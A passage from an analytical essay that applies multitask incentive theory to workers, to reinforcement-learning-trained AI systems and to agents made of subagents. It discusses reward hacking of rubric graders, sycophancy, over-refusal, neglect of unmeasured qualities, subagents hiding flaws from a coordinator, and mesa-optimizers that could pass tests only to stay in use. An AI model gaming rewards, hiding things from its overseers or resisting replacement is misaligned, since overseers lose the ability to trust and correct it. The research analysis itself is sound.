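Weak effects in medicine may have a second cause. A 2012 policy brief by Julia James, which Hong and colleagues cite, suggests that performance pay made no significant difference in American hospitals because they already had to report the quality of their care to the public. If a hospital's reputation depends on those reports, it has an incentive to do well on them even without a bonus, much as a worker on piece rates already has an incentive to produce more.

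Hong and colleagues list other studies that find some support for the theory, including work on doctors, nursing homes, bus drivers and a government bureaucracy. But they judge the evidence from before their experiment to be mixed and the effects mostly small.

### When quality holds up or improves

Field experiments by Bruce Shearer, by Oriana Bandiera and colleagues, and by Tanjim Hossain and John List found that incentives for quantity had no effect on quality. Florian Englmaier and colleagues found that making workers more aware of their piece rate raised output with little change in quality. None of these studies was designed to test the multitask theory directly, but a theory of neglect has to account for their results.

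Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, found that workers on piece rates produced higher-quality work than workers on a fixed wage, which goes further against the standard prediction. They attribute this to workers not knowing how well the employer can check their work. An employer who cannot judge quality would be unwise to pay by the piece, so a worker offered a piece rate may infer that the employer is good at checking and take more care.

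This explanation keeps the reasoning of Holmstrom and Milgrom and adds that workers infer from the pay scheme how well the employer can inspect their work. It also limits the result, because the signal works on people who are new to an employer or have no experience of how she inspects. The workers in Fujian knew their factories, and many had seen similar bonuses in busy seasons, so a letter about a one-day bonus probably told them nothing new about inspection. The signal should also weaken if employers who cannot check quality offer piece rates to look as though they can, because workers would eventually find out that nobody had noticed their mistakes.

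Gratitude is another possible explanation. In an experiment by Hossain and King King Li, workers improved the quality of their work in response to a high piece rate, although their income did not depend on quality. Min-Taec Kim and Robert Slonim found that people paid a high fixed wage for data entry made fewer errors without entering more data. In both cases the unpaid effort depended on how generously the employer treated the workers. In the multitask model, the amount of work an agent gives freely is a fixed feature of the agent's costs. If generous pay increases that amount, a large bonus can draw effort away from quality but also make the worker more willing to supply it, so quality could rise or fall. Hong and colleagues caution that several studies in this literature used temporary or irregular workers, whose gratitude may not tell us much about long-serving factory workers.

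Kathrin Manthei and Dirk Sliwka studied the combination of subjective judgment and objective measures in a bank. Hong and colleagues report that objective performance measures raised profits in this experiment, even though the employees had several tasks. This result is consistent with the theoretical case in which a measure supports a supervisor's judgment, rather than the one in which it undermines her promises. Profit is also a broader measure than a count of sales, because it falls if employees neglect something that soon costs the bank money. It would not show damage that takes years to appear, such as customers slowly losing trust in the advice they receive.

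### Which condition separates the cases?

In the studies that found no loss of quality, workers were usually either penalized for poor work or observed by someone whose opinion mattered. At the auto glass company Lazear studied, a worker who fitted a windshield badly had to replace it at his own expense. This gave workers a strong incentive for quality, even though the piece rate rewarded only quantity.

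Hossain and List ran their experiment in one of the factories that Hong and colleagues later used, but with tasks whose quality managers could observe, and the bonus for quantity did no harm. Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and Laszlo Sandor found the same contrast within a single job when they paid referees of an economics journal to submit their reports on time. The referees became much faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

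If visibility matters this much, the published evidence probably understates how often people neglect unmeasured work. Researchers usually rely on employers' records, and an employer who records quality can also act on it. The tasks most exposed to neglect are those nobody records, so they seldom appear in any data set. Hong and colleagues found a clear loss partly because they paid for measurements the factories did not have.

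Visibility cannot be the only condition, however. The piece-rate workers in Fujian had as little to fear from inspection as the fixed-wage workers, yet the bonus did not significantly reduce their quality. The fixed-wage workers had more unpaid effort to withdraw. Before the bonus, they worked well below the speed they could reach and got about 98 of every 100 steps right, even though no one could have traced a mistake to them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for weak incentives depends on protecting this kind of effort, so it should apply best to workplaces that now pay fixed wages and get good work in return, and less to those that already pay by the piece.

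The theory also requires that the tasks compete, and it is often hard to tell in advance whether they do. The thank-you letter in Fujian made people faster with no clear change in their log defect rate, while the bonus made them faster still but visibly lowered quality. The same two tasks may therefore compete weakly at a moderate pace and strongly at a high one.

No study described here varied these conditions one at a time. Hong and colleagues assigned the bonus at random, but base pay, type of task and room for error all differed between the two groups of factories. For a cleaner test, researchers could give everyone in one factory the same job and the same bonus, and tell a random half of them that inspectors would trace each mistake to the worker who made it. In another test, they could assign the base wage at random for some months before introducing the bonus.

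For employers who cannot wait for such tests, Hong and colleagues recommend that a principal who finds it hard to pay for every dimension of a job should at least observe the unpaid dimensions and perhaps publish the results. The factories could do this cheaply by writing a worker's number on each item they already sample. Published results would be subject to Goodhart's law, though, and the remedy works only if unrewarded work leaves a trace that an inspector can examine, as a badly packed clock does and a student who has stopped asking questions does not.

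## Does the result hold for an agent that is trained rather than paid?

The workers in Fujian weighed a bonus against the effort of earning it, but an AI system trained by reinforcement learning makes no such comparison. In this kind of training, a program scores the system's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the system to produce more outputs like the high-scoring ones. Engineers call the score a reward, but the system cannot spend it, does not dislike risk and does not get tired. However, its computation is limited, so using more on one aspect of an answer leaves less for the others.

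In the earlier model's terms, a trained agent has r = 0 and no disutility of effort until its budget runs out. All tasks are then perfect substitutes, as they were for the home remodeller, who divided his hours as the homeowner asked when paid a fixed wage. A designer cannot count on a machine to be as willing, because training is largely how she gets it to do what she asks.

### Why a smaller reward may change nothing

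If a system's only aim is a measured reward R, weakening the incentive has no effect by itself. The output with the highest R also has the highest αR for any positive α, so cutting the reward to a tenth does not change which output is best. A worker would respond to the cut because he weighs his pay against his effort, which is as burdensome as before. If α is zero, all outputs get the same reward and training has no direction.

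One common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), cancels the multiplier on the reward. As Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rubric Dropout*, the system writes several answers to one question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do rewards ten times as large.

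The multiplier matters again if the designer penalizes the system for changing. Many training methods include a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the system's outputs have moved from those of an earlier version. Suppose the earlier version gives a padded answer and a plain answer equally often, and the reward is α for the padded one and nothing for the plain one. Without a penalty, any positive α pushes the system towards padding every time. With a penalty equal to the KL divergence, the rate of padding that maximizes reward minus penalty is e^α/(1 + e^α), which is 73 percent at α = 1 and 95 percent at α = 3. The earlier version's habits now have the same role as the remodeller's unpaid hours, and a weak reward preserves more of them. Under GRPO the designer would have to raise the penalty or stop training sooner to preserve them. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites work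 by Leo Gao and colleagues, who found that beyond a certain KL distance quality fell while the reward kept rising.

Wages can still matter when the work involves a trained system. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) derives the best linear contract for a paid party that chooses which language model to run on a task and how much computation to buy. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which language models responded to contracts and monitoring in simulated games. Those studies concern how a system responds to incentives after training, so they do not show whether a smaller reward during training would protect the work its designer cannot measure.

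### One budget, two sources of effort

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to a system that divides a fixed budget of computation among several qualities of its output, such as accuracy, clarity and honesty. Each extra unit of computation devoted to a quality adds less than the one before. The principal gives each quality a weight w, but her evaluation covers only some of the qualities. Each measured quality also has a reward weight m (r in the paper).

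They assume that the system behaves as if it maximised a mixture of the reward and the principal's own values. Its weight on a measured quality is

λm + (1 − λ)w,

and its weight on an unmeasured quality is

(1 − λ)w.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the reward, rather than the principal's values, drives the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang claim only that the system's choices look as though it contained such a formula, not that it does contain one.

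Their first proposition is that every unmeasured quality gets less effort than in the first best, provided that it gets some in both cases, and that the principal loses value as a result. In the proof, the system's weight on an unmeasured quality is exactly 1 − λ times the principal's, while its weight on a measured quality is more than 1 − λ times hers, because m adds to it. The system divides its budget so that the last unit of effort is worth the same to it on every quality. If some unmeasured quality got its first-best effort or more, every other unmeasured quality would also get at least its first-best effort, and every measured quality would get more than that. The total would then exceed the budget, which is impossible.

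Suppose there are two qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, with an effort budget of 1 and w = m = 1. The first best is an even split, worth 1.41. With λ = 0.5, the system's weights are 1 and 0.5. Because each quality is the square root of effort, the system's best efforts are proportional to the squares of these weights, a ratio of 1 to 0.25.

| λ | Effort on the measured quality | Effort on the unmeasured quality | Share of value lost |
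|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 29% |

### Is the neglect inevitable?

Wang and Huang present this neglect as a structural result that no training method can avoid, but the table shows that it can be too small to matter. The proposition also assumes that m is greater than zero. With λ = 0.9, lowering m from 1 to 0.1 cuts the loss from 23 percent to about 4.5 percent. At m = 0 all the system's weights are proportional to the principal's, and the system reaches the first best, as with the fixed wage. λ and m matter only through the ratio of λm to (1 − λ)w, so a system with λ = 0.9 and m = 1/9 splits its effort exactly as one with λ = 0.5 and m = 1 does.

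Muting the reward therefore works only if the system already puts some weight on w. Wang and Huang attribute that weight to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare outputs, and the system's reward comes from a model that predicts which ones people prefer. That reward is also a measured signal. If the people comparing answers cannot tell a true one from a plausible one, the system may learn to aim for plausibility. Suppose it ends up with a weight of 1 on the measured quality and 0.5 on the other. Then even with m = 0 it splits its budget 0.8 to 0.2 and loses 5 percent.

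A language model's concern for the unmeasured quality might instead come from the human writing it learns to predict before anyone rewards it. This is closer to the pleasure that Holmstrom and Milgrom's workers take in their first hours of work. But a bonus in their model doesn't change the worker's tastes, whereas training changes the system itself, and its new habits remain when the reward stops. This also makes λ hard to measure. Wang and Huang propose to estimate it by comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation, but a system that had lost its concern for the unmeasured quality might behave the same way in both conditions and look well aligned.

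Another weakness is the assumption that evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does. A system that maximises a single overall grade still reaches the first best if the grade weights every quality as the principal does. Baker's vector model gave the same result for an exact measure that points in the right direction. Wang and Huang reply that a single score leaves the system uncontrolled in every other direction, but the system can choose the right mix without a separate reading for each quality. Their proof relies on the stronger assumption that some qualities have no effect on the reward at all. That is often realistic, because a grader who overlooks a kind of error cannot mark it down, but it has to be shown in each case.

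Wang and Huang also offer designers an index for each quality, the system's weight divided by the principal's. A designer can often calculate how a reward model responds to each quality, which an employer can seldom do with a supervisor. The index correctly ranks unmeasured qualities as the most neglected. But their rule that a measured quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort is wrong. With λ = 0.5, w = 1 and m = 0.5, the measured quality has an index of 0.75, yet the system puts 0.69 of its budget into it, more than the first-best share of one half. This happens because the other quality's index is even lower.

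### Do more tools make it worse?

Some AI systems can use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Wang and Huang argue that each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, there are 55 qualities to check with ten tools and 5,050 with a hundred. An evaluator who can run five checks per tool would cover 91 percent of the qualities with ten tools and 10 percent with a hundred. As the number of tools grows, coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of that number.

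They conclude that distortion grows without limit. Their assumptions imply that coverage falls, but not that distortion grows. For the growth in distortion they rely on their first proposition, which compares one system with the first best and does not show that loss rises as coverage falls. Extending the example above to many equally valuable qualities with λ = 0.9 gives a different pattern.

| Share of qualities measured | Share of effort spent on them | Share of value lost |
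|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 4% |
| 50% | 99% | 23% |
| 10% | 92% | 42% |
| 1% | 50% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 4% |

When the evaluation covers very few qualities, extra effort on them soon brings little return, and the system's own concern determines how it uses the rest of its effort. If λ = 1, the system has no such concern, and the loss keeps rising as fewer qualities are measured, reaching 68 percent when a tenth are measured and 90 percent when a hundredth are.

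Counting pairs of tools may also exaggerate how many checks an evaluator needs. If one tool passes the wrong file to another, the finished program may not run, and a single test of the program would catch the error. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, nevertheless scores distortion by how few test items involve each quality, then multiplies the score by a heuristic factor based on the number of tools. With ten tools the factor is about 6.6, so a score of 0.2 rises to the maximum of 1. Wang and Huang suggest the better check of giving the same model different numbers of tools and tracking a quality that no reward covers.

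### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, had already studied a machine with no concern of its own for what its designer wants, the case λ = 1. In their model, a person values many attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. She gives a robot an objective that includes only some of these attributes. They prove (Theorem 1) that if the robot's optimisation settles down, every attribute she left out ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective.

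They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, and the squares of their four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the others at 7, for a total of 16. A robot told to maximise the first two can raise the total to 20, with all four at 5, but it then keeps increasing those two at the expense of the others. If no attribute can fall below zero, the first two end at 7.07 and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

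A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. The neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough, and moving the world far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. In Wang and Huang's model, by contrast, a neglected quality falls to zero at worst. Their model fits a system that leaves something undone, such as careful documentation, while the model with unlimited loss fits one that uses something up, such as a community's trust.

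Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain in its objective would then be a true gain, but the robot would have to know which attributes to leave alone. The second is for the designer to revise the objective at intervals, naming the attributes on which another unit of resources is worth most to her. In the example, she would name revenue and engagement until all four attributes reached 5 and then stop the robot. The second remedy works only if the robot never wastes resources and moves slowly enough for her to react.

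### Experiments that leave a quality out

Several recent experiments train a language model with a rubric, a list of criteria that a second model uses to grade each answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and scientific questions and compared it with the original. In a medical run with an accurate grader, three stronger models using the rubric judged the trained version better on 86 percent of prompts. When such models judged quality without the rubric, they rated the original better on 78 percent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Ninety percent of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9 percent was for errors and other faults.

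The declines fit the theory, but a fixed budget does not explain them, because the answers grew longer and the system did worse while spending more computation. Extra material earns credit under the rubric but also brings errors, much like the activity in Baker's model that raises the measure and does harm. The evidence is limited because the judges were language models, each configuration ran only once, and Mahmoud and colleagues call the link between the rubrics' gaps and the decline correlational.

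The experiment helps to separate neglect from gaming. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against combining the two in one rate. In the medical runs with a weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With the accurate grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Better grading thus removed much of the gaming, but overall quality still fell about half as much as it did with the weak grader.

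Other researchers have added a reward for the neglected quality. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on solvable maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. A guess might earn a reward but an admission of ignorance could not, and the training could cut a model's rate of refusing unanswerable questions by more than 80 percent. They then replaced a tenth of the problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded refusal on those. In a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the refusal rate on unanswerable maths problems rose from 1 percent to 73 percent. The model also refused 94 percent of unanswerable factual questions, though its training problems were all maths. Its accuracy on five sets of solvable problems fell by 0 to 8 percentage points. The refusal rate of a model with 1.5 billion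 parameters barely recovered.

This is stronger evidence of causation, because the researchers changed what the reward covered and the neglected behaviour returned. It also shows that measuring a second quality can take little effort, although the researchers had to know which quality was missing and be able to write problems that tested it.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) compares four rewards for teaching models to withhold certain information. Under a lexical reward, which scores an answer by the words it contains, the two smallest models refused almost everything and stopped being helpful on broader topics. Larger models stayed more helpful but revealed more of what they should have withheld. Only a rubric-based reward consistently kept helpfulness high and leaks low.

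However, adding weight to a quality does not always improve it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on models trained to describe business processes. A reward with extra weight on semantic quality (faithfulness of meaning) produced slightly lower semantic quality than the unweighted reward, and also worse syntax. The proposed explanation is that the answers within each group already scored alike on semantic quality, so comparing them gave the training little to learn from. Wang and Huang's model, in which a larger m always draws more effort to its quality, leaves out the need to find better answers before training can reinforce them.

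Adding one reward can also weaken the effect of another. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reports that the company had not tested for sycophancy before release. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the incident cannot show how much the ratings alone contributed.

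### Stopping early and hiding the criteria

Yang and colleagues scored their models every 20 training steps with a stronger judge that was not used to compute the reward. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72 percent. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5 percent and fell by more than 20 points within 600 steps.

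Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by dropping a random part of the rubric at each step. When they dropped about half the criteria, the stronger judge's average score on the scientific questions late in training was 57.4 percent, compared with 50.4 percent with the full rubric. This resembles the coin toss that Ederer and colleagues proposed for workers, but it cannot work through risk aversion. On average, the random rubric favours the same answers as the full one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the randomness discourages the system from relying on any single criterion, though they do not claim to have shown this.

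Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have done better than either method did late in training. Early stopping is a practical form of muted incentive for a trained system, but it requires a good independent judge. The one in this experiment cost 20 times as much as the judge used for training.

### Code that passes its tests

Programming offers a test outside the laboratory, because code that passes its tests may still be hard to maintain. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) finds that code written by AI agents can affect later maintenance in ways that checking only the immediate task would miss. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) notes that no developer of these models reports the complexity of their code or its "code smells", patterns that suggest poor design. It also cites an analysis of 4,442 Java assignments that found no direct correlation between passing tests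 and overall quality.

Yet the largest of these comparisons does not show general neglect. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 proposed code changes from five commercial agents and from matched human contributors through review and 90 days of maintenance. As a group, the agents introduced fewer patterns that suggest security flaws than the humans did, and no agent's code required more maintenance per line than human code. The agents differed widely, however. Developers reversed one agent's changes half as often as human changes and another's 1.3 times as often.

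Human reviewers may have rejected the worst code before it could need maintenance, and a count per line misses the harm of writing more lines than necessary. Maintainability may also have been rewarded, since a company may train for qualities that it does not report. An outsider who does not know what the reward covered cannot tell whether good results count against the theory or whether the company measured more than passing tests.

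## Can the parts of one agent neglect the goals of the whole?

Wang and Huang treat a trained system as a single chooser with one set of weights, but many agents contain several choosers. A company has departments, and a language model may divide a programming job among several copies of itself. In *Subsystem Alignment*, Demski and Garrabrant (2018) ask how an agent made of parts can keep them from working against each other. They warn that an agent designed to build houses should not create a subagent that cares only about stairs. This brief example contains almost everything the multitask model needs.

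### Stairs and the house around them

Suppose the house-building agent has a coordinator that divides computing time among the parts and decides which of their proposals go into the plan. One part, a subagent that designs the stairs, has ten minutes of computation for each house. It can spend that time making the stairs strong, even and comfortable, which a checking program scores. It can also spend the time on how well the stairs fit the house, which no program scores, for instance by keeping the bottom step clear of the kitchen door.

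| Term | School | House-building agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The district | The coordinator |
| Agent | The teacher | The stairs subagent |
| Effort | Hours of work | Minutes of computation |
| Measured task, t1 | Tested skills | Strength and comfort of the stairs |
| Unmeasured task, t2 | Curiosity and writing | Fit with the rooms around them |
| Reward | A bonus for test scores | Credit, influence or more computation |

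The coordinator can reward a part by keeping or strengthening it when its earlier designs scored well (credit), by adopting its proposals more often (influence), or by giving it more computing time for the next house. None of these works quite like a wage. Extra computing time, for example, lets the stairs subagent do more of the scored work, whereas a bonus does not make a teacher any better at drilling students. That time comes from some other part, such as the one that plans the plumbing. The incentive strength α therefore affects both how a part uses its time and how much of the agent's time it gets.

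The coordinator is itself a part, so "principal" here refers to a role inside the agent. Some agents have no coordinator. In a neural network, the training algorithm distributes the credit, and it is an open question whether the components of a trained network choose anything.

### Why build an agent like this?

Demski and Garrabrant give three reasons why an agent might come to have parts with other aims. They call them subgoals, pointers and search.

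Dividing a task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to complete it. Otherwise, an agent building a house would have to compare every possible staircase with every possible kitchen, so it assigns the stairs to one part of itself. Ideally, that part would want stairs only as part of a house. But a subagent that understood everything a house is for would duplicate the whole agent, and dividing the work would save nothing.

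The part therefore needs a pointer, a reduced version of the main goal that still leads back to the full goal. Asking for good stairs then turns into asking for stairs that the coordinator will accept as good. Demski and Garrabrant know of no easy way to ask a subsystem to do X, rather than to convince the wider system that it is doing X, without giving it the entire goal.

Their distinction covers both neglect and manipulation. A subagent that spends all ten minutes on strong, comfortable stairs that block the kitchen door has neglected the house, but its report to the coordinator is honest. If it leaves the door off the drawing it submits, it has manipulated the measure, which it can do only if it has some influence over what the coordinator sees. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a longer survey by the same two researchers, gives an extreme example of manipulation. An agent that wants to save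 the world sets up a subagent to make money, and the subagent proposes plans that seem only to make money but would destroy the world to make more of it.

Search creates parts that nobody designed. When engineers cannot write a solution, they search a large space of programs and keep the one that scores best. The winner may itself be a program that searches for something, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. That program's objective must have produced good scores in the cases tried during the search, but it will usually be simpler than the original goal. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a search for a pizza-maker finds one that enjoys kneading dough. A mismatch can arise between the score and what the engineers want, and also between the score and the program's objective. Demski and Garrabrant see evolution as a real case, because it selects for reproduction but has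 produced people who want many other things.

They are less worried about parts that humans design or that an agent sets up on purpose, and think alignment may not be so difficult there. When a search finds the part instead, the engineers have to rely on testing, which can establish surprisingly little. For example, a program might be supposed to print only the digit 1. An observer who wanted to be certain, just by watching, that it would never print a 0 would have to wait for a time that grows faster than any computable function of the program's length. A part that performs well only to stay in use could pass every test anyone has time to run.

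### Do parts have goals of this kind?

In the comments on the essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that it seems to assume subagents with long-term goals. He argued that a subagent could instead pursue its subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only normal strategies. When he writes a post, he just tries to write a good one and rarely thinks about how it serves his other goals. But he doesn't recheck every word, and he suspects he would judge an unfamiliar strategy by his overall goals. He concludes that it is wrong to describe him, while writing, as having a long-term preference for the best possible post.

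This is a good objection to the more dramatic cases, since a stairs subagent with ten minutes and a catalogue of staircases cannot take over the agent. But a time limit does not make the subagent check whether the stairs fit with the kitchen door, and it may leave even less time for that check. Shah's normal strategies offer more protection against neglect, because habits formed while a person was pursuing all of their goals tend to include steps that serve the unmeasured ones. A new subagent, or one that training has changed a great deal, may have no such habits.

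A reader who writes as nostalgebraist argued that engineers already deal with mismatches between a program's objective and their own goals, and can usually limit the damage without any philosophical advance because they control what the program's output can affect. One of nostalgebraist's own models only chooses which items to show to a user, so the commenter thought not much could go wrong even if a superhuman intelligence replaced it. David Manheim, Garrabrant's co-author on the variants of Goodhart's law, replied that however clever a subsystem is, it lacks the information to serve the full objective if the engineers cannot pass that objective to it.

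The two comments concern different harms. A narrow output limits what a part can do, which often makes a badly specified part safe enough to use, but it does not make the part do what its objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender only chooses what to show, yet in their model the community's well-being still falls to its minimum. The commenter could fairly answer that in most products the damage is small and someone will notice it. Garrabrant himself thought it unrealistic that a subsystem that programmers deliberately included would grow too powerful and pursue exactly the objective they gave it. He expected things to go wrong in a more random direction.

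### What neglect requires

A part of an agent can neglect the whole in the way the multitask model describes only if four conditions hold. The part's score must affect what it does or how much it gets to do. Its effort must be limited, and scored and unscored work must compete for that effort. The part must also give little or no weight of its own to the unscored work.

Suppose the subagent has ten minutes to divide between its scored work (t1) and the fit (t2), and the house is worth t1 × t2. The best split is five minutes each, which makes the house worth 25. The subagent chooses the split that maximises t1 × t2^v, where v is the weight it gives to the fit relative to its score, so it spends 10v/(1 + v) minutes on the fit.

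| Weight on the fit, v | Minutes on the score | Minutes on the fit | Value of the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 22 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

A weight of 1 would make the subagent the second house-builder that Demski and Garrabrant want to avoid. But half that weight recovers almost 90% of the value, so a rough pointer may be good enough. This assumes that the first few minutes spent on the fit are the most useful. If that time were worthless until the subagent understood the entire house, a rough pointer would achieve little.

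As with Wang and Huang's trained system, weakening the reward for the score helps only if v is above zero. With v = 0.25, cutting the reward to a quarter of its strength would lead the subagent to split its time evenly.

**Response to the score.** A part that returns a standard staircase from a catalogue does not change when its reward changes. Demski and Garrabrant consider avoiding the problem this way, by having the agent search over staircases without creating anything that cares about them. However, the coordinator may still respond to the scores. Suppose there are two unchanging versions of the stairs part, one that spends all its time on scored work and one that spends a fifth of its time on the fit. Each starts with 50 minutes, and after every house the coordinator divides 100 minutes between them in proportion to their last scores. If the score equals the minutes of scored work,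 the ratio of the first version's time to the second's grows by a quarter each round. After ten rounds the first version has about 90 of the 100 minutes, and the time spent on the fit has dropped from 10 minutes to about 2, although no part has chosen to neglect it.

**Scarce effort.** The conflict disappears if the subagent has effort to spare. Suppose the checking program cannot tell a good staircase from a better one, so the score stops rising after five minutes. The subagent cannot raise its score with the remaining five minutes, so it will spend them on the fit if it gives the fit even a tiny weight, and the house is worth 25. If it gives the fit no weight, it is indifferent, like the remodeller on a fixed wage, and will check the fit only if the coordinator asks.

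The same calculation may help with both tasks. To work out how steep the stairs must be, the subagent may need to find out where the ceiling beams and doors are, which is most of the work of making the stairs fit. The tasks are then complements, and a stronger reward for the score would improve performance on both.

Sometimes the measured result depends on the unmeasured work. The coordinator could score the stairs by simulating somebody walking from the front door to a bedroom, so that a blocked door lowers the score. If the score is now t1 × √t2, a subagent whose only objective is its score spends 3.3 minutes on the fit, even though nobody measures the fit separately, and the house is worth 22. In Baker's terms, the measure now responds to both tasks, although not quite in the right proportion.

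Given these possibilities, neglect of an unmeasured goal is far from inevitable. It is most likely when the unscored work takes a long time to affect the score, as with stairs that become slippery after ten years, and when the agent distributes its resources mainly by recent results.

### The person as an organisation

In the 1970s, economists began to describe individual people as having parts with different goals. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) model a person as an organisation with one planner and a series of doers, one for each period of life. Each doer decides how much to spend in its period and cares only about the satisfaction this brings, whereas the planner's preferences depend on the satisfaction of all the doers. Shefrin (2025) describes the version published in 1981 as the first formal economic model of decision-making by two systems.

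Suppose a person has a lifetime income of 90 to spend over three periods, and the planner values each period's spending at its square root. The planner would spend 30 in each period, for a total value of 16.4. The first doer, left alone, would spend all 90, for a total value of 9.5. Shefrin and Thaler compare this with the control problems of a firm and argue that people solve it with similar methods. For many years, people joined Christmas clubs, a kind of savings account, even though the accounts paid no interest. This makes little sense for a unified saver, but it is reasonable for a planner who wants to keep money out of a doer's reach.

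In this model the planner values only the doers' satisfactions, so every component of the whole's goal is already some doer's goal. But no doer has any reason to balance these goals against one another. A house can suffer in the same way if its stairs, kitchen and bathroom each have a capable part in charge, but no part is rewarded for keeping all three in proportion.

Later work used evidence from neuroscience to decide how to divide the agent into parts. *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) studies two systems that differ in their information, in how far ahead they look and in how strongly temptation affects them. The system that lacks information does best to allow more consumption only in return for more work. A person who must work an extra hour for another treat will ask for it only if it is worth the hour, so the request shows how strong the desire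 is. If the problem is temptation, a cap on consumption works better. In a column for VoxEU, Brocas and Carrillo compare their approach with the theory of the firm, which advanced once economists stopped treating a firm as a single player and studied the conflicts inside it.

The model in *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) comes closest to the house-building agent. Its principal is a central executive system, which neuroscientists associate with parts of the prefrontal cortex that become more active when people do two tasks at once. Its agents are three brain systems that each perform one task. Neurons in a system respond only to features of their own task, so Alonso and colleagues model the systems as selfish. No system can pay another. The central system has a fixed amount of resources to distribute but lacks information about how much two of the three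 systems need.

They prove that the central system should set a cap for each system whose needs it cannot see. Such a system never loses by asking for more, so its own request must not raise its cap, but a low request from the other one can. In the house example, suppose 12 minutes are available and planning the layout could use all of them. The stairs and heating parts each need between 0 and 12 minutes, with every amount equally likely, and only the part itself knows how many. If shortfalls are equally harmful for all three tasks and the harm grows with the square of the shortfall, each of the two parts is guaranteed 2.4 minutes. If the heating needs only 0.9 minutes, the cap for the stairs rises to 3.4.

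The caps produce a pattern that would not occur if the coordinator knew each part's needs. When the stairs and heating need 2 minutes each, both get all of it and the layout gets 8, but a fully informed coordinator would leave each of the three tasks 1.3 minutes short. When they need 9 minutes each, they get 2.4 each, but a fully informed coordinator would give them 3. So the agent does easy jobs perfectly and difficult ones badly. If the brain's resources cover all needs, every system gets enough, as when an agent has effort to spare.

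Alonso and colleagues also ask whether one system should handle both tasks whose needs are hidden. A single system for stairs and heating would divide its time between them just as the coordinator would wish, but it would ignore the layout. They find that merging the two systems is better than keeping them separate when their tasks matter little compared with the remaining one, and worse when they matter a lot.

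The parts in this model neglect each other's tasks. Its central system maximises the sum of the three systems' performance, so the model leaves out any goal that has no system of its own. The neglect also depends heavily on the assumption that the systems are selfish. Alonso and colleagues defend this assumption partly on the grounds that cooperation would require extra connections, since each system would have to learn what its resources were worth elsewhere. Demski and Garrabrant's reason for giving parts a simplified goal is similar. But Alonso and colleagues regard it as an open question whether evolution would produce selfish, cooperative or partly cooperative systems. Ainslie, a psychiatrist who studies impulsive choice, argues that self-control needs neither a separate faculty of will nor brain centres with incompatible goals. In his account, people who discount the future steeply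 predict their own later choices and make something like a contract with themselves. Evidence that people struggle with temptation therefore does not establish that they contain a planner and doers.

### When a proxy is good enough

An agent that cannot observe everything it values still has to give its parts some target. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) examines when this does harm. It starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that optimising a proxy drives every attribute it omits to its lowest value. That result alone does not make the proxy bad, because the omitted attributes may matter little or the gain elsewhere may be large.

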